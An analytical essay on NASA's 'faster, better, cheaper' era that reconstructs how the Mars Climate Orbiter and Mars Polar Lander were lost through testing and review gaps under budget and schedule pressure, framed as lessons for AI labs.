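# Schedule and Cost Pressure in NASA's Faster, Better, Cheaper Era and Its Lessons for AI Labs

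## Faster, better, cheaper and the meaning of assurance

"Faster, better, cheaper" was NASA's policy in the 1990s of flying more and smaller missions on short schedules and capped budgets. Daniel Goldin began it soon after he became the agency's administrator in April 1992, and for several years it went well. In late 1999, NASA lost four spacecraft at Mars. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in September, and Mars Polar Lander and the two small Deep Space 2 probes it carried were lost in December. For the orbiter and the lander, investigators found fairly ordinary mistakes that testing and review should have caught, and much of what they wrote concerns how far tight budgets and fixed dates had weakened those checks. Competing AI companies also have to decide how much to test before a deadline, so the NASA record has some bearing on them, though it is harder to say how much.

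### From a few large missions to many small ones

At the end of the 1980s, almost all of NASA's planetary budget went to a handful of large missions. In his foreword to Niebur's official history, *NASA's Discovery Program* (2023), Michael Neufeld writes that the requirement to fly everything on the Space Shuttle had delayed these missions. He also describes NASA's unsuccessful first attempt at cheaper missions, a planned series of low-cost "Planetary Observers" of which it built only one, Mars Observer. That spacecraft ran well over budget, partly because engineers had to redesign it for a different rocket after the 1986 Challenger accident. By Goldin's later count, NASA had been launching about two planetary spacecraft a decade.

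NASA also had political problems. Lambright (2001), in *Transforming Government*, describes an agency in disarray. The Cold War, its original reason for existing, had ended, the White House and Congress had agreed to cap federal spending, and the Hubble Space Telescope had gone into orbit with a flawed mirror. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush replaced the administrator, a former astronaut, with Goldin, an executive at the aerospace contractor TRW. According to Neufeld, the model for reform was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme, which had worked quickly and taken risks. When the Mars Observer mission, which cost about $1 billion, failed in 1993, Goldin used the loss to push his approach through, with Mars as the showcase.

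The change hit hardest at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech runs for NASA and which had built most of the agency's large spacecraft. By December 1995 it had laid off hundreds of people. Galileo had just reached Jupiter, and Cassini was the only large spacecraft still to come. A NASA veteran told the Los Angeles Times, for its article *Ancient Mariners of Space*, that he was watching "one of the last of the Queen Marys".

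### What Goldin asked of projects

Goldin set JPL its task in a speech on 28 May 1992: "How can we do everything better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety?" NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) quotes the line. It was written by a panel under Thomas Young, a retired Lockheed Martin executive, that examined the Mars programme after the losses. The report takes "safety" here to mean mission success, so Goldin's stated goal, at least, did not trade reliability for speed.

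In practice he wanted newer technology, fewer managers at headquarters, and smaller missions, so that one failure would cost less. The Discovery Program, for example, limited each of its small planetary missions to $150 million in 1992 dollars, excluding the rocket. NASA hoped to launch one every 18 to 24 months and to cancel any that ran far over budget or behind schedule, though it found cancelling missions much harder than announcing that it would. In 1996, a class of NASA project managers who helped draft policy used the same cost ceiling to define "fast track" projects and added a three-year limit.

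Goldin also moved work to private industry and cut the government's supervision of it, so NASA's role shifted from technical support towards administering contracts, according to Government Executive's *NASA urged to get serious about 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001). NASA called this a change from "oversight" to "insight". The board that investigated the orbiter's loss, led by Arthur Stephenson, director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, noted in its second report for NASA (2000) that the change left far fewer resources for monitoring contractors.

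Goldin also told people that they could fail. Spear (2000), in *NASA FBC Task Final Report*, lists "It's OK to fail!" among the directives and adds that few understood it. Goldin meant that a manager could honourably lose a mission by trying something difficult, but not through an engineering mistake. In 2000 he told JPL's staff that he expected two or three setbacks in every ten missions. Ward (2010), in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, counts 16 missions that NASA flew under the slogan in eight years.

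Mars Pathfinder made the policy seem to work. It landed on Mars on 4 July 1997, bouncing to a stop inside airbags, and released a small rover, Sojourner. The mission's web pages drew more than half a billion visits. It cost a fraction of the billion dollars that had been normal for a planetary mission, and Lambright writes that it seemed to vindicate Goldin.

One successful landing is weak evidence for a management method, though, and Pathfinder had an advantage that later projects lacked. Its manager, Tony Spear, recalls that headquarters let the project adjust the mission's scope to fit the budget. He thinks NASA then demanded too much of some second-generation missions. *A Year of Mars News* (Cowing, 2000) points out that NASA had settled Mars Polar Lander's design before Pathfinder landed, so the lander's engineers could learn little from Pathfinder's success.

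### A policy without a definition

Nobody at NASA had written down what "faster, better, cheaper" meant. In December 1997 the agency's advisory council asked how anyone could achieve all three, or measure them. Goldin replied, "I mean better, I mean faster, and I mean cheaper," according to NASA Watch's *Read Dan Goldin's Lips* (1997). Spear interviewed hundreds of people in and around NASA and found that everyone had their own definition, and a favourite line was that you could pick any two. The Young team found no established definition and wrote its own. A year later NASA's inspector general was still asking for a written policy, according to Nextgov's *Fine-tune 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001).

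Goldin had urged people to take risks, but the Young team found that without a definition, project managers differed over which risks were prudent. After the fact, the team specified that a project may accept the risks of promising new technology or valuable science, but not those caused by too little testing, weak review or goals that its budget cannot cover.

That is a sensible line, but using it to judge the policy creates a problem. The team concluded that faster, better, cheaper is effective if "properly applied". It had also included independent reviews and realistic testing in its definition of the policy, after seeing what happened to the projects that skimped on them. By that definition, any project that cuts its tests has misapplied the policy, so the policy itself can hardly fail. This leaves open whether capped budgets and fixed dates make such cuts likely, which is what matters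 to anyone working under similar pressure elsewhere.

### Assurance and its parts

Assurance is the testing, analysis, review and oversight that give people reason to believe a system will work, and will fail safely if it fails. Engineers could in principle build a perfect spacecraft without any of it, but they could not know it was perfect until it arrived.

Deep-space missions need a lot of assurance because a spacecraft can perform thousands of functions correctly and still be lost to one mistake, as the Young team observed in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000). A week after the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, NASA said that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of the agency's checks and balances to detect it (SpaceRef, *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*). Assurance is also easy to cut, because dropping a test saves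 money and leaves the spacecraft unchanged, whereas everyone can see when an instrument is missing.

The boards used a small vocabulary for the parts of assurance, and most of it has a household equivalent.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification meets the real need. A wardrobe built exactly to its drawing passes verification, but it fails validation if the drawing made it too short for the owner's coats. Mars '98, the project that built the orbiter and the lander, had trouble with both checks. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the orbiter's ground software violated a written specification about units. The lander's software had no requirement to ignore a false touchdown signal, so checking the code against its requirements could not have caught that flaw.

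"Test as you fly," a rule Spear put in capitals, means testing a system in the configuration and conditions in which people will use it. For example, a walker learns more about new boots by wearing them up a hill in the rain with a full pack than by trying them on the shop carpet.

Margin is spare money, time, mass or performance that a project holds back to absorb problems. Planetary missions need it more than most projects do. Launch opportunities for Mars last about a month and come roughly 26 months apart, which fixes the schedule. The choice of rocket fixes the weight, the selected instruments fix the performance, and under Goldin the cost was fixed too. The Young team argued that with these four fixed, only margin and risk can change, and that every unexpected problem adds risk if a project has no margin.

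A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and works back through everything that could cause it. If a car won't start, for example, the cause might be the battery, the fuel or the starter motor, and a battery problem might come from age, a loose cable or lights left on overnight. The analysis is only as reliable as the evidence people accept for ruling out each cause. After losing the orbiter, JPL had more than 50 senior experts work on a fault tree for the lander's descent. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), they listed the fault that probably destroyed the lander, but had no concerns about it after hearing from the contractor about the software and its testing.

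Independent review is examination by qualified people who do not answer to the project under review. House buyers get this when they hire their own surveyor instead of relying on the seller's. Closure is the formal decision that somebody has dealt with a concern from a review. If the surveyor finds damp, closure might come after a second visit with a moisture meter or after the seller simply says the wall is fine, and the paperwork can look the same in either case.

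Finally, an anomaly report is a formal record of unexpected behaviour that people track until they have resolved it. JPL called its version Incident, Surprise, Anomaly. A problem recorded this way will get some kind of answer, while one mentioned informally may not. Through the spring and summer of 1999, the orbiter's navigators noticed that their figures disagreed, but they raised this only informally.

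### Who did what in Mars '98

NASA Headquarters set the objectives, requirements and limits. In 1996 it delegated management of whole programmes to its field centres, and JPL took charge of the Mars Surveyor Program, which was to send two missions to Mars at each launch opportunity. Within that programme, JPL's Mars '98 office managed the project, designed the missions and their navigation, did system engineering and kept responsibility for mission assurance. The prime contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, designed and built both spacecraft and led their assembly and testing.

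To save money, JPL had created a separate Mars Surveyor Operations Project to fly all the Mars missions. It took over both spacecraft at launch, when the manager who had led their development stopped being responsible for them. Lockheed Martin monitored and commanded the spacecraft from Denver while JPL navigated them from California, so the navigators relied on Lockheed Martin for data about thruster firings. According to the Young team, the operations team was responsible for four spacecraft at once, including Mars Global Surveyor, which was already orbiting Mars.

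This left some doubt about who was in charge. When the Stephenson board asked who the mission manager was, people hesitated, and one answered that the flight operations manager was acting like a mission manager without holding the title.

Deep Space 2 was part of NASA's New Millennium Program, not Mars '98. The program existed to test new technology in flight. Deep Space 2's two probes, each about the size of a basketball, travelled on the stage that carried the lander to Mars.

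### The losses and the reports on them

NASA received four sets of findings within about four months. Stephenson's board examined the loss of the orbiter, first giving urgent advice for the lander, which was still on its way, and then reviewing project management across the agency. John Casani of JPL chaired the laboratory's own reviews of all the losses, which included an internal report on the orbiter dated 11 November 1999. Young's team reviewed the Mars programme as a whole. Spear wrote about the faster, better, cheaper policy. Goldin had given him that job in July 1999, about two months before NASA lost the orbiter, and NASA (2000) described the result as a set of personal observations.

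| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 1998 | Launch of Mars Climate Orbiter |
| 3 January 1999 | Launch of Mars Polar Lander with the Deep Space 2 probes |
| 23 September 1999 | Loss of Mars Climate Orbiter |
| 10 November 1999 | Stephenson board, first report |
| 3 December 1999 | Loss of Mars Polar Lander and both Deep Space 2 probes |
| 13 March 2000 | Stephenson board, second report |
| 13 March 2000 | Spear's report on faster, better, cheaper |
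| 14 March 2000 | Young team's reports (public on 28 March) |
| 22 March 2000 | Casani board's report on the lander and the probes (public on 28 March) |

The reports agree on a good deal, but they are not fully independent of one another. Robert Sackheim, a propulsion specialist, sat on both the Stephenson and Casani boards and advised Young. Casani also advised Young, whose team oversaw Casani's review. More than half of the Casani board's 15 members worked at JPL or had retired from it, and Spear had spent his career there. But these insiders were hard on their own institutions, and their criticism is easier to believe than praise would have been.

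### What each kind of evidence can answer

Investigators can determine what destroyed a spacecraft if it left traces. The orbiter left months of tracking data, but the lander was designed to send nothing during its descent. The Casani board therefore had to infer a probable cause from ground tests, and for the Deep Space 2 probes it could not identify one.

The evidence about why nobody caught the faults in time comes from interviews, staffing records and the minutes of old reviews. Investigators who already know that a project failed find warnings more easily than the people working on it did. A thin staff or a missed test on one failed project also does not show that successful projects were any better off, which can only be learned by comparing missions. The Young team compared six missions, three successes and three failures, which is enough to suggest a pattern but not to establish it.

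NASA's record after 2000 provides evidence on whether the remedies worked and what drawbacks they had. According to Niebur's history, stricter reviews and paperwork made missions slower and more expensive, and the Discovery cost cap had effectively more than doubled by 2023. Theories of how organisations drift towards accidents give reasons to expect the same trouble outside spaceflight, though a theory can fit a disaster well in hindsight and still be of little use for prediction.

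Only evidence about AI companies can settle whether any of this is happening at them. Some of that evidence comes from outside investigators and journalists. Much of the rest comes from the companies' own reports about themselves, such as system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found.

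## How Mars Climate Orbiter was lost

Investigators found that Lockheed Martin's ground software had used the wrong unit in the data on small thruster firings that it gave JPL's navigators, so the navigators misjudged the spacecraft's path. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter came about 170 km closer to Mars than they had planned and flew into the atmosphere. It either broke up there or passed through and went into orbit around the Sun.

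The fullest account is the Stephenson board's first report for NASA. The board wrote it in under four weeks, in time for the lander's arrival. Two JPL teams had already begun their own inquiries and helped the board by sharing their draft findings.

### Why the thrusters fired so often

The orbiter used reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels inside the spacecraft, to control which way it pointed. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the spacecraft turns in the other. This uses no fuel, but a wheel has a maximum speed, so it can't resist a steady twist forever.

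Sunlight exerts a tiny pressure on whatever it hits, and because the orbiter's single 5.5-metre solar array stuck out on one side, that pressure steadily twisted the spacecraft. Its reaction wheels had to spin faster and faster to keep it pointing the right way. Before the wheels reached their limit, the spacecraft slowed them down and fired small thrusters to hold itself steady, a procedure called angular momentum desaturation. The thrusters also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, and the navigators had to account for every push.

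The navigators expected few of these thruster firings. They were also flying Mars Global Surveyor, whose solar arrays are symmetrical, so sunlight pushes about equally on both sides. The orbiter's array was asymmetrical, and its designers had planned to cancel the imbalance by turning the spacecraft 180 degrees every day, in what they called "barbecue" mode. Engineers later concluded from further studies that the spacecraft could do without the daily turn, and the project dropped it from the flight plan, but nobody told the navigators. The firings came 10 to 14 times more often than they expected.

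Dropping the turn may have been a reasonable decision, since the wheels could work without it. But it made a small error in each firing matter much more, and the people best placed to notice this did not know about the change.

### Pound-seconds in place of newton-seconds

To work out how much a thruster firing changes a spacecraft's velocity, engineers need the impulse, which is the force multiplied by the time it acts. After each firing, the orbiter sent data to the ground, where a program called SM_FORCES ("small forces") calculated the impulse and put it in a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the program used pound-seconds. The navigation software followed the specification and treated every number in the file as newton-seconds.

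One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. An illustrative firing of one pound-second gives an idea of the size. Dividing impulse by mass gives the change in velocity, and the orbiter had a mass of 629 kg at launch:

- The real push was 4.45 newton-seconds, and 4.45 ÷ 629 is about 0.0071 metres per second, or 7 mm/s.
- The navigation software read the same push as 1 newton-second, and 1 ÷ 629 is about 0.0016 metres per second, or 1.6 mm/s.

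The missing 5.5 mm/s is roughly a snail's pace, but over 100 days it would carry a spacecraft about 47 km off course if nobody corrected for it, and the orbiter fired its thrusters many times. The real drift was more complicated, because gravity bends the path and the navigators kept updating their estimates from radio tracking. The whole flight covered 461 million miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, so a miss of 170 km is about one part in four million.

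The spacecraft's own computer did the same calculation correctly in metric units, and only the program on the ground was wrong. The board found that the ground program's developers needed more training in how to follow the interface specification and why it mattered. In its second report for NASA, the board called the development team's inexperience a key factor in the error. Some new members had too little training, and the project had not given them experienced colleagues to learn from.

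Noel Hinners, a Lockheed Martin vice president, told the Los Angeles Times, "It was launched that way." He also said all data exchanges for Mars Global Surveyor had been in metric units. The navigators therefore had little reason to suspect the units, which may partly explain why nobody checked them.

### Why radio tracking did not expose the error

Navigators on Earth locate a distant spacecraft mainly from its radio signal. If the spacecraft is moving away, the signal's frequency drops slightly, just as a siren sounds lower once an ambulance has passed. This Doppler shift measures speed very precisely, but only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, so it barely changes if the spacecraft drifts sideways.

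Most of the thrust from the orbiter's firings acted at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, so the tracking data contained only a faint trace of the error. Much of the thrust also acted at right angles to the orbiter's direction of travel, which lowered the altitude of its closest approach to Mars.

There were still signs of trouble as the orbiter approached Mars. The navigators calculated its path in three ways: from Doppler data, from range data (the distance to the spacecraft), and from both together. The Doppler-only estimates consistently put the spacecraft closer to the planet than the others did, and the navigators never found out why.

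The board later criticised JPL for relying entirely on tracking a single spacecraft from Earth, since small undetected pushes may add up over a long flight. For the lander, JPL planned to also track a spacecraft already orbiting Mars at nearly the same time as the lander, but this method was not working when Mars Climate Orbiter arrived.

### How the error survived for nine months

The project could have found the error before launch. An engineer could have fed a firing of known size through the ground program and the navigation software, then compared the resulting change in velocity with a hand calculation. A discrepancy by a factor of 4.45 would have been hard to miss. The board saw no sign of such an end-to-end test, and it could not establish whether anyone independent had checked the ground software.

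Such a test also needs an expected answer from a source other than the program's developers. If the testers had taken their expected figure from thruster data in pounds, the program's output would have matched it and the program would have passed. The interface specification could have prevented this, but the developers did not use it properly when writing or testing the program. The project also failed to identify the program as critical to the mission, so it did not get the review it needed. That oversight is understandable, because the program ran on the ground and its work must have looked like bookkeeping.

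For the first four months after launch, the navigators could not use the files because they also had formatting errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation. (In its second report the board mentioned almost six months without telemetry from the ground system, so it may have been counting something slightly different.) During this time Lockheed Martin's staff emailed the navigators when the thrusters fired, and the navigators estimated the effect themselves.

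The navigators began using the corrected files in April 1999, and within a week they could see that the figures understated the effect of the thruster firings. They had described the problem accurately five months before the orbiter reached Mars, but they pursued it by email and did not file a formal Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report. Some people on the project did not know what these reports were for.

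The orbiter also routinely sent Earth its own, correct calculations of the velocity changes, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the units error.

The navigators had very little time to look into any of this. The operations project was running three Mars missions at once, and Mars Global Surveyor had been having problems in flight. Only the head of the navigation team and one navigator assigned to the spacecraft handled the orbiter's navigation before its arrival. For the lander, JPL promised round-the-clock navigation cover for a brief period before landing. The board doubted that three navigators could provide this, and one could not have provided it for the orbiter.

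The navigators also knew too little about the spacecraft. A separate team had planned the orbiter's navigation during development, and none of its members moved to operations. The navigators who took over arrived shortly before launch and had missed the main design reviews and all the ground software testing. They assumed that the orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor. No independent specialists reviewed their analysis, and their line managers at JPL had little contact with them.

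Past success probably made all this seem less alarming. JPL had navigated spacecraft between the planets for 30 years, and the board found a widespread belief that "Orbiting Mars is routine."

In *Houston, we have a problem*, Oberg (2000) puts more of the blame on managers. He writes that they did not take the navigators' worries seriously and assumed all was well unless someone could prove otherwise, as NASA's managers had before the Challenger accident. Afterwards they faulted the navigators for not documenting their concerns. The board divided the blame more evenly, finding that the navigators did not get their concerns across and that the engineers operating the spacecraft did not understand them. Both accounts could be true, because two overworked navigators who don't know a spacecraft well can say that its figures look odd but will struggle to prove it is in danger.

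### The fifth correction manoeuvre

On 15 September the orbiter carried out its fourth and last planned course correction. It was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars at its first closest approach after the engine burn that would put it into orbit. Estimates of that altitude fell after the correction.

| Stage | Altitude of closest approach |
|---|---|
| Target of the fourth correction | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates over the following week | 150 to 170 km |
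| Estimate about an hour before the engine burn | As low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude the orbiter could survive | 80 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, using the correct units | 57 km |

By the board's account, every altitude estimate before the burn was above 80 km, so the team never had a figure that meant certain loss. Still, the first drop in the estimates should have worried them more than it did. If a spacecraft turns out to be at least 56 km from where a manoeuvre should have put it, something is probably wrong with the calculations, and the apparent margin above 80 km came from the same calculations. SpaceDaily's *Was Danger To Mars Probe Ignored* (1999) made a similar argument within three weeks of the loss, and added that JPL normally expected to know the altitude to within 10 km.

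The flight plan allowed for a fifth correction, which could have raised the orbiter to a safer altitude. The team discussed it shortly before the engine burn and decided against it. They had not finished the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and they had no agreed criteria for when to use it. The commands for the burn were already on board, and there was not enough time to send up a new manoeuvre, carry it out and check the result. A change of orbit might also have made the orbiter late to start relaying the lander's signals in December. The project did not fully involve the scientists who knew Mars best in the decision.

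SpaceDaily, relying on Aviation Week and an anonymous engineer, reports that managers decided against an extra manoeuvre on 19 September. They thought it might trigger a protective shutdown just before the burn, and that this risk outweighed the benefit of raising the altitude on the basis of uncertain navigation data. If that is right, they did weigh the risks, but with numbers already corrupted by the units error. The article also claims that tracking data indicated the fatal altitude of 57 km several hours before the burn, but that slow processing and a shift change delayed the warning. This is hard to reconcile with the board's account, in which the estimate one hour before the burn was 110 km. Thomas Gavin, a senior JPL manager, denied a rumour that the navigators had warned him in person.

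NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a staff training case study, is harsher on the team and concludes that it based its decision on the timeline instead of the risk. This is probably the clearest case of schedule pressure affecting a decision during the orbiter's flight. The pressure came from the movements of the planets and another mission's needs, as well as from any choices NASA's managers had made. But managers could have had the manoeuvre ready months earlier, which would have made the timeline less important.

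The main engine started at 09:00:46 UTC on 23 September. A little over four minutes later, the orbiter went behind Mars and its signal vanished, 49 seconds earlier than the team had predicted. The signal should have returned after about 21 minutes, but it never did. Controllers tried to regain contact until 25 September.

On 27 September the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies in the velocity figures, and two days later they had found the error. It was evidently not very hard to find once both groups were looking for it. The comparison with the previous nine months is a little unfair, since by then everyone knew that something had gone badly wrong and they no longer had an orbiter to fly.

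### The eight contributing causes

The board named the use of the wrong units as the one root cause. It then listed eight contributing causes, meaning factors that led to the root cause or made its consequences worse:

1. Errors in modelling the spacecraft's velocity changes went undetected.
2. The navigation team was unfamiliar with the spacecraft.
3. The team did not perform the fifth correction manoeuvre.
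4. Systems engineering, the work of making the parts of a mission fit together, did not deal adequately with the move from development to operations.
5. Different parts of the project communicated poorly.
6. The navigation team had too few people.
7. Staff had too little training.
8. Verification and validation did not adequately cover the ground software.

These eight items overlap. Unfamiliarity, understaffing and poor training all describe the situation of the same few navigators, and an error going undetected describes the accident more than its cause. Most of the list concerns the flight. Only the gaps in verification and in the programmers' training do much to explain how the error got into the software and stayed there until launch.

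The board wrote this list for the team flying the lander, so it concentrated on problems that could still affect that mission. This may be why the list does not mention the project's budget, which nobody could have changed in time. The board discussed money and staffing cuts in its second report, so the eight causes are not its full explanation of the loss.

### The error or the checks

Whether the wrong units were the root cause depends on what the term means. NASA's rules defined a root cause as the first action, or failure to act, in the chain leading to a mishap that policy, procedure or an individual's compliance could have controlled. Because the root cause has to come first, the definition will tend to pick out a mistake rather than the later failure to catch it.

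NASA officials emphasised the failure to catch the error more than the error itself. Edward Weiler, the head of space science, said in a JPL news release that the error was not the problem. His colleague Carl Pilcher told the Los Angeles Times that the systems for recognising and correcting human error had failed. Gavin, quoted in NASA's training case study, thought it "unfair to rely on any one person." In its summary for NASA, the Young team called the units error the "direct cause" but blamed deficient oversight, testing and independent analysis for letting it through. Stephenson came close to this view, saying in NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Failure Board Releases Report* (1999) that other factors had allowed the error "to be born, and then let it linger and propagate".

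Nobody disagreed much about the facts, but they disagreed about which one was most important. Even if one accepts the board's definition, it does not settle the question, because it does not specify how far back investigators should look. If inexperience was a key factor in the units error, then the decision to leave new programmers without training or mentors came earlier in the chain, and policy could have controlled that too. One could go back further, to the decision about how many experienced people the project would get.

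Mars Climate Orbiter would probably have survived if the units had been right, or if somebody had caught the error by testing the software end to end or properly following up the anomaly of April 1999. These checks matter more for preventing future losses, because a rule about units prevents only mistakes about units. In its detailed report for NASA, the Young team argued that errors are inevitable in complex space systems, so the processes around them must be able to detect and correct them.

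The officials' view also has problems. People can describe almost any accident as a failure of the checks, and blaming the whole system leaves nobody in particular responsible. Pilcher said that this "was not a failure of Lockheed Martin," although the company's software had violated a written specification. The loss also doesn't show that the orbiter's checks were weaker than those on successful missions, which may just have had fewer serious errors to catch. The board's definition at least identifies a specific mistake that other teams can look for.

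The Mars Polar Lander team looked for the same error. The board told them to verify their units and audit all the data passing between Lockheed Martin and JPL. According to NASA's case study, they corrected the software, and the lander reached Mars on the right course. It was then lost during descent, probably because of an unrelated software fault that testing had also missed.

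## How Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 were lost

Mars Polar Lander's descent engines probably shut down about 40 metres above the ground because its software had mistakenly recorded a touchdown a minute earlier, when the landing legs unfolded. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 80 km/h, though nobody has been able to confirm this account.

Most of the evidence comes from the Casani board's report, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*. The board had no wreckage or signal, and had not expected to find a probable cause. It went through the landing step by step, asking how each part could have failed and how well it had been tested.

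### The descent

The lander appeared to be working normally as it approached Mars on 3 December 1999. It entered the atmosphere at an angle of about 13.1 degrees, well within the permitted range around its target of 13.25 degrees, so bad navigation probably did not destroy it. At 12:02 p.m. Pacific time it turned to face the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and the signal stopped as planned. It should have landed at 12:14 and started transmitting 24 minutes later, but controllers received no signal.

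The descent took about five and a half minutes, and the lander had to carry it out on its own. It had to open a parachute, drop its heat shield, unfold three legs at an altitude of about 1,500 metres and find the ground by radar. Then it had to separate from the parachute and the backshell (the rear half of its protective casing) and brake with 12 small engines. It was meant to touch down at 2.4 metres per second, roughly jogging pace.

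The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they might tip the lander over. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. A signal from any one leg was enough to stop the engines, so they would still stop if the lander came down at a tilt or a sensor failed. But this also meant that a single false signal could destroy the lander if the software accepted it too early.

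### How the software stored a false touchdown

When the legs sprang open, the jolt could trip a sensor for a few hundredths of a second. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. It started reading before the lander reached the atmosphere, but it was supposed to act on the result only from 40 metres down. Simplified to one leg, the logic was:

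```
at the start:
    touchdown = FALSE
    sensor_good = TRUE
    shutdown_enabled = FALSE

every 10 milliseconds:
    previous = current
    current = sensor reading
    [MISSING LINE: touchdown = FALSE]
    if previous and current are both TRUE:
        touchdown = TRUE
    if touchdown and sensor_good and shutdown_enabled:
        stop the engines

once, at 40 metres:
    if previous and current are both TRUE:
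        sensor_good = FALSE
    shutdown_enabled = TRUE
```

Without the missing line, nothing ever set "touchdown" back to false. A lift button works in much the same way, and the lift still stops at the floor after the person who pressed the button has let go. For a leg that gave a long enough false signal, the values would have changed like this:

| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored touchdown | Sensor judged good | Shutdown enabled |
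|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | False | Yes | No |
| Legs spring open | Contact, very briefly | True | Yes | No |
| The following minute | No contact | True | Yes | No |
| Check at 40 metres | No contact | True | Yes | Yes |
| Next reading | No contact | True | Yes | Engines stop |

The designers had planned for faulty sensors. A sensor that reported contact at 40 metres had to be wrong, so the software would mark it as bad and ignore it. This check worked for a sensor stuck in the "on" position. But a leg that had bounced a minute earlier had stopped moving by then, so its sensor passed the check, and the software then used the old result from the bounce.

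At 40 metres the lander was falling at about 13 metres per second. Without its engines, it would have accelerated under Martian gravity (about 3.7 metres per second squared) and hit the ground a little over two seconds later at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, which is about nine times the planned landing speed.

### How likely the false signal was

After the loss, engineers looked at how long the false signals lasted. In many tests, on a development model and on the lander's own legs before launch, the average was between 5 and 33 milliseconds. With readings 10 milliseconds apart, a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can never produce two positive readings in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. If a signal lasts d milliseconds, where d is between 10 and 20, and starts at a random moment, the chance is (d − 10) ÷ 10.

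The development model's legs had been tested so often that they might no longer behave like new ones, so engineers used the lander built for NASA's planned 2001 mission instead. They cooled it to Martian temperatures in a vacuum chamber and unfolded its legs twice.

| Test | Length of false signal on each leg | Chance of a stored touchdown |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12, 26.5 and 7.3 ms | 20%, 100% and 0% |
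| Second | 16, 12 and 25 ms | 60%, 20% and 100% |

A false signal from one leg was enough to cause a crash, so a landing with the results of either test would have failed. Two tests are a small sample, and six of the earlier tests produced no false signal, though the board suspected a problem with the sensor or leg in those six. Most of the other evidence also supported a false signal as the cause. JPL called it "almost a certainty" that at least one leg had produced a signal that the software would accept.

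### How the fault got through testing

One of the project's requirements for the whole spacecraft could have prevented this. Under it, use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height that engineers later changed to 40 metres. The requirement was meant to guard against failed sensors and brief false signals, but it mentioned neither. When engineers turned the spacecraft's requirements into a software specification, they carried over the other touchdown requirements but left this one out. The programmers then had no written reason to clear the stored result at 40 metres, and the testers, who worked from the specification, had no such requirement to test.

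Another requirement made things worse. The software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere to keep the processor's workload constant, because sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on earlier missions. The board thought, in hindsight, that it would have been better not to read the sensors at all above 40 metres.

Some people on the project knew about the false signals, which had appeared in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997, but nobody recognised why they mattered. Two weeks later, engineers held a walkthrough of the touchdown code, in which they checked it together for mistakes. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signals, was not there. The board suspected that the mechanical engineers had not told the software and systems engineers about the test results in time. It added that even a systems engineer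 who had heard about the results might still have assumed that the 40-metre rule took care of the problem.

A test a year later came closer to exposing the fault. On 4 June 1998 engineers unfolded the legs on the assembled spacecraft with the touchdown software running. The false signals probably occurred, but nobody saw them. The software also failed to register a touchdown when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, because a mistake in a wiring drawing had led to the sensors being connected wrongly. The technicians rewired the sensors and repeated the footpad test, and the software detected a touchdown, but they did not unfold the legs again.

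Pushing on a footpad shows only that a real touchdown will register, whereas the original test was meant to show what happens when the legs spring open. The check probably seemed sufficient because the cause of the sensors' earlier failure had been found and they now worked. The board thought that repeating the original test "might have detected" the fault. That seems about right, since someone would also have had to notice the stored value or continue the test to the 40-metre stage. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons, recommends rerunning a test after correcting a deficiency in it unless there is a clear reason not to.

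Another test had given the engineers some false reassurance. They simulated a sensor that was permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it and stopped the engines when the other legs touched down. Nobody simulated a sensor that came on briefly and then went off.

During a test run on the 2001 lander, an engineer accidentally pressed the touchdown button too early, noticed the mistake and let go. He was surprised when the engines then shut down too soon. By 20 January 2000, about seven weeks after the loss, Lockheed Martin was presenting charts on the problem.

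Another logic error also survived the walkthroughs and tests. The lander was supposed to switch to a backup radio receiver if it received nothing from Earth for a set time after landing. But the software would not start the countdown until it had received a command, which a broken receiver could never deliver. Even if the countdown had started, the 24-hour timer would never have run out, because it restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep and the lander never stayed awake that long. The tests missed the error because they began with a successful landing and working communications. It was much less dangerous than the touchdown fault, since a separate set of commands would usually have made the switch a few days later, but it is some evidence that the touchdown fault was not an isolated mistake.

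### The review before the landing

JPL had one more chance to find the fault when its team of more than 50 experts worked through a fault tree for the descent. For each possible failure, they studied the design documents and test programme and interviewed people who had built the lander or were flying it. Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing reassured them about the false touchdown signal. Their final report is dated 1 December 1999, two days before the landing.

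The description was wrong. It presumably reflected what Lockheed Martin's engineers believed, since the fault later surprised them too. The code did not do what its designers had intended, and the people who built it were likely to describe what they had intended. To find the fault, the experts would have needed to run the software with a brief false signal or have someone diagram its logic from the code itself. JPL made a related point about the earlier walkthroughs, which had used no logic diagrams and left people to look for errors by reading code.

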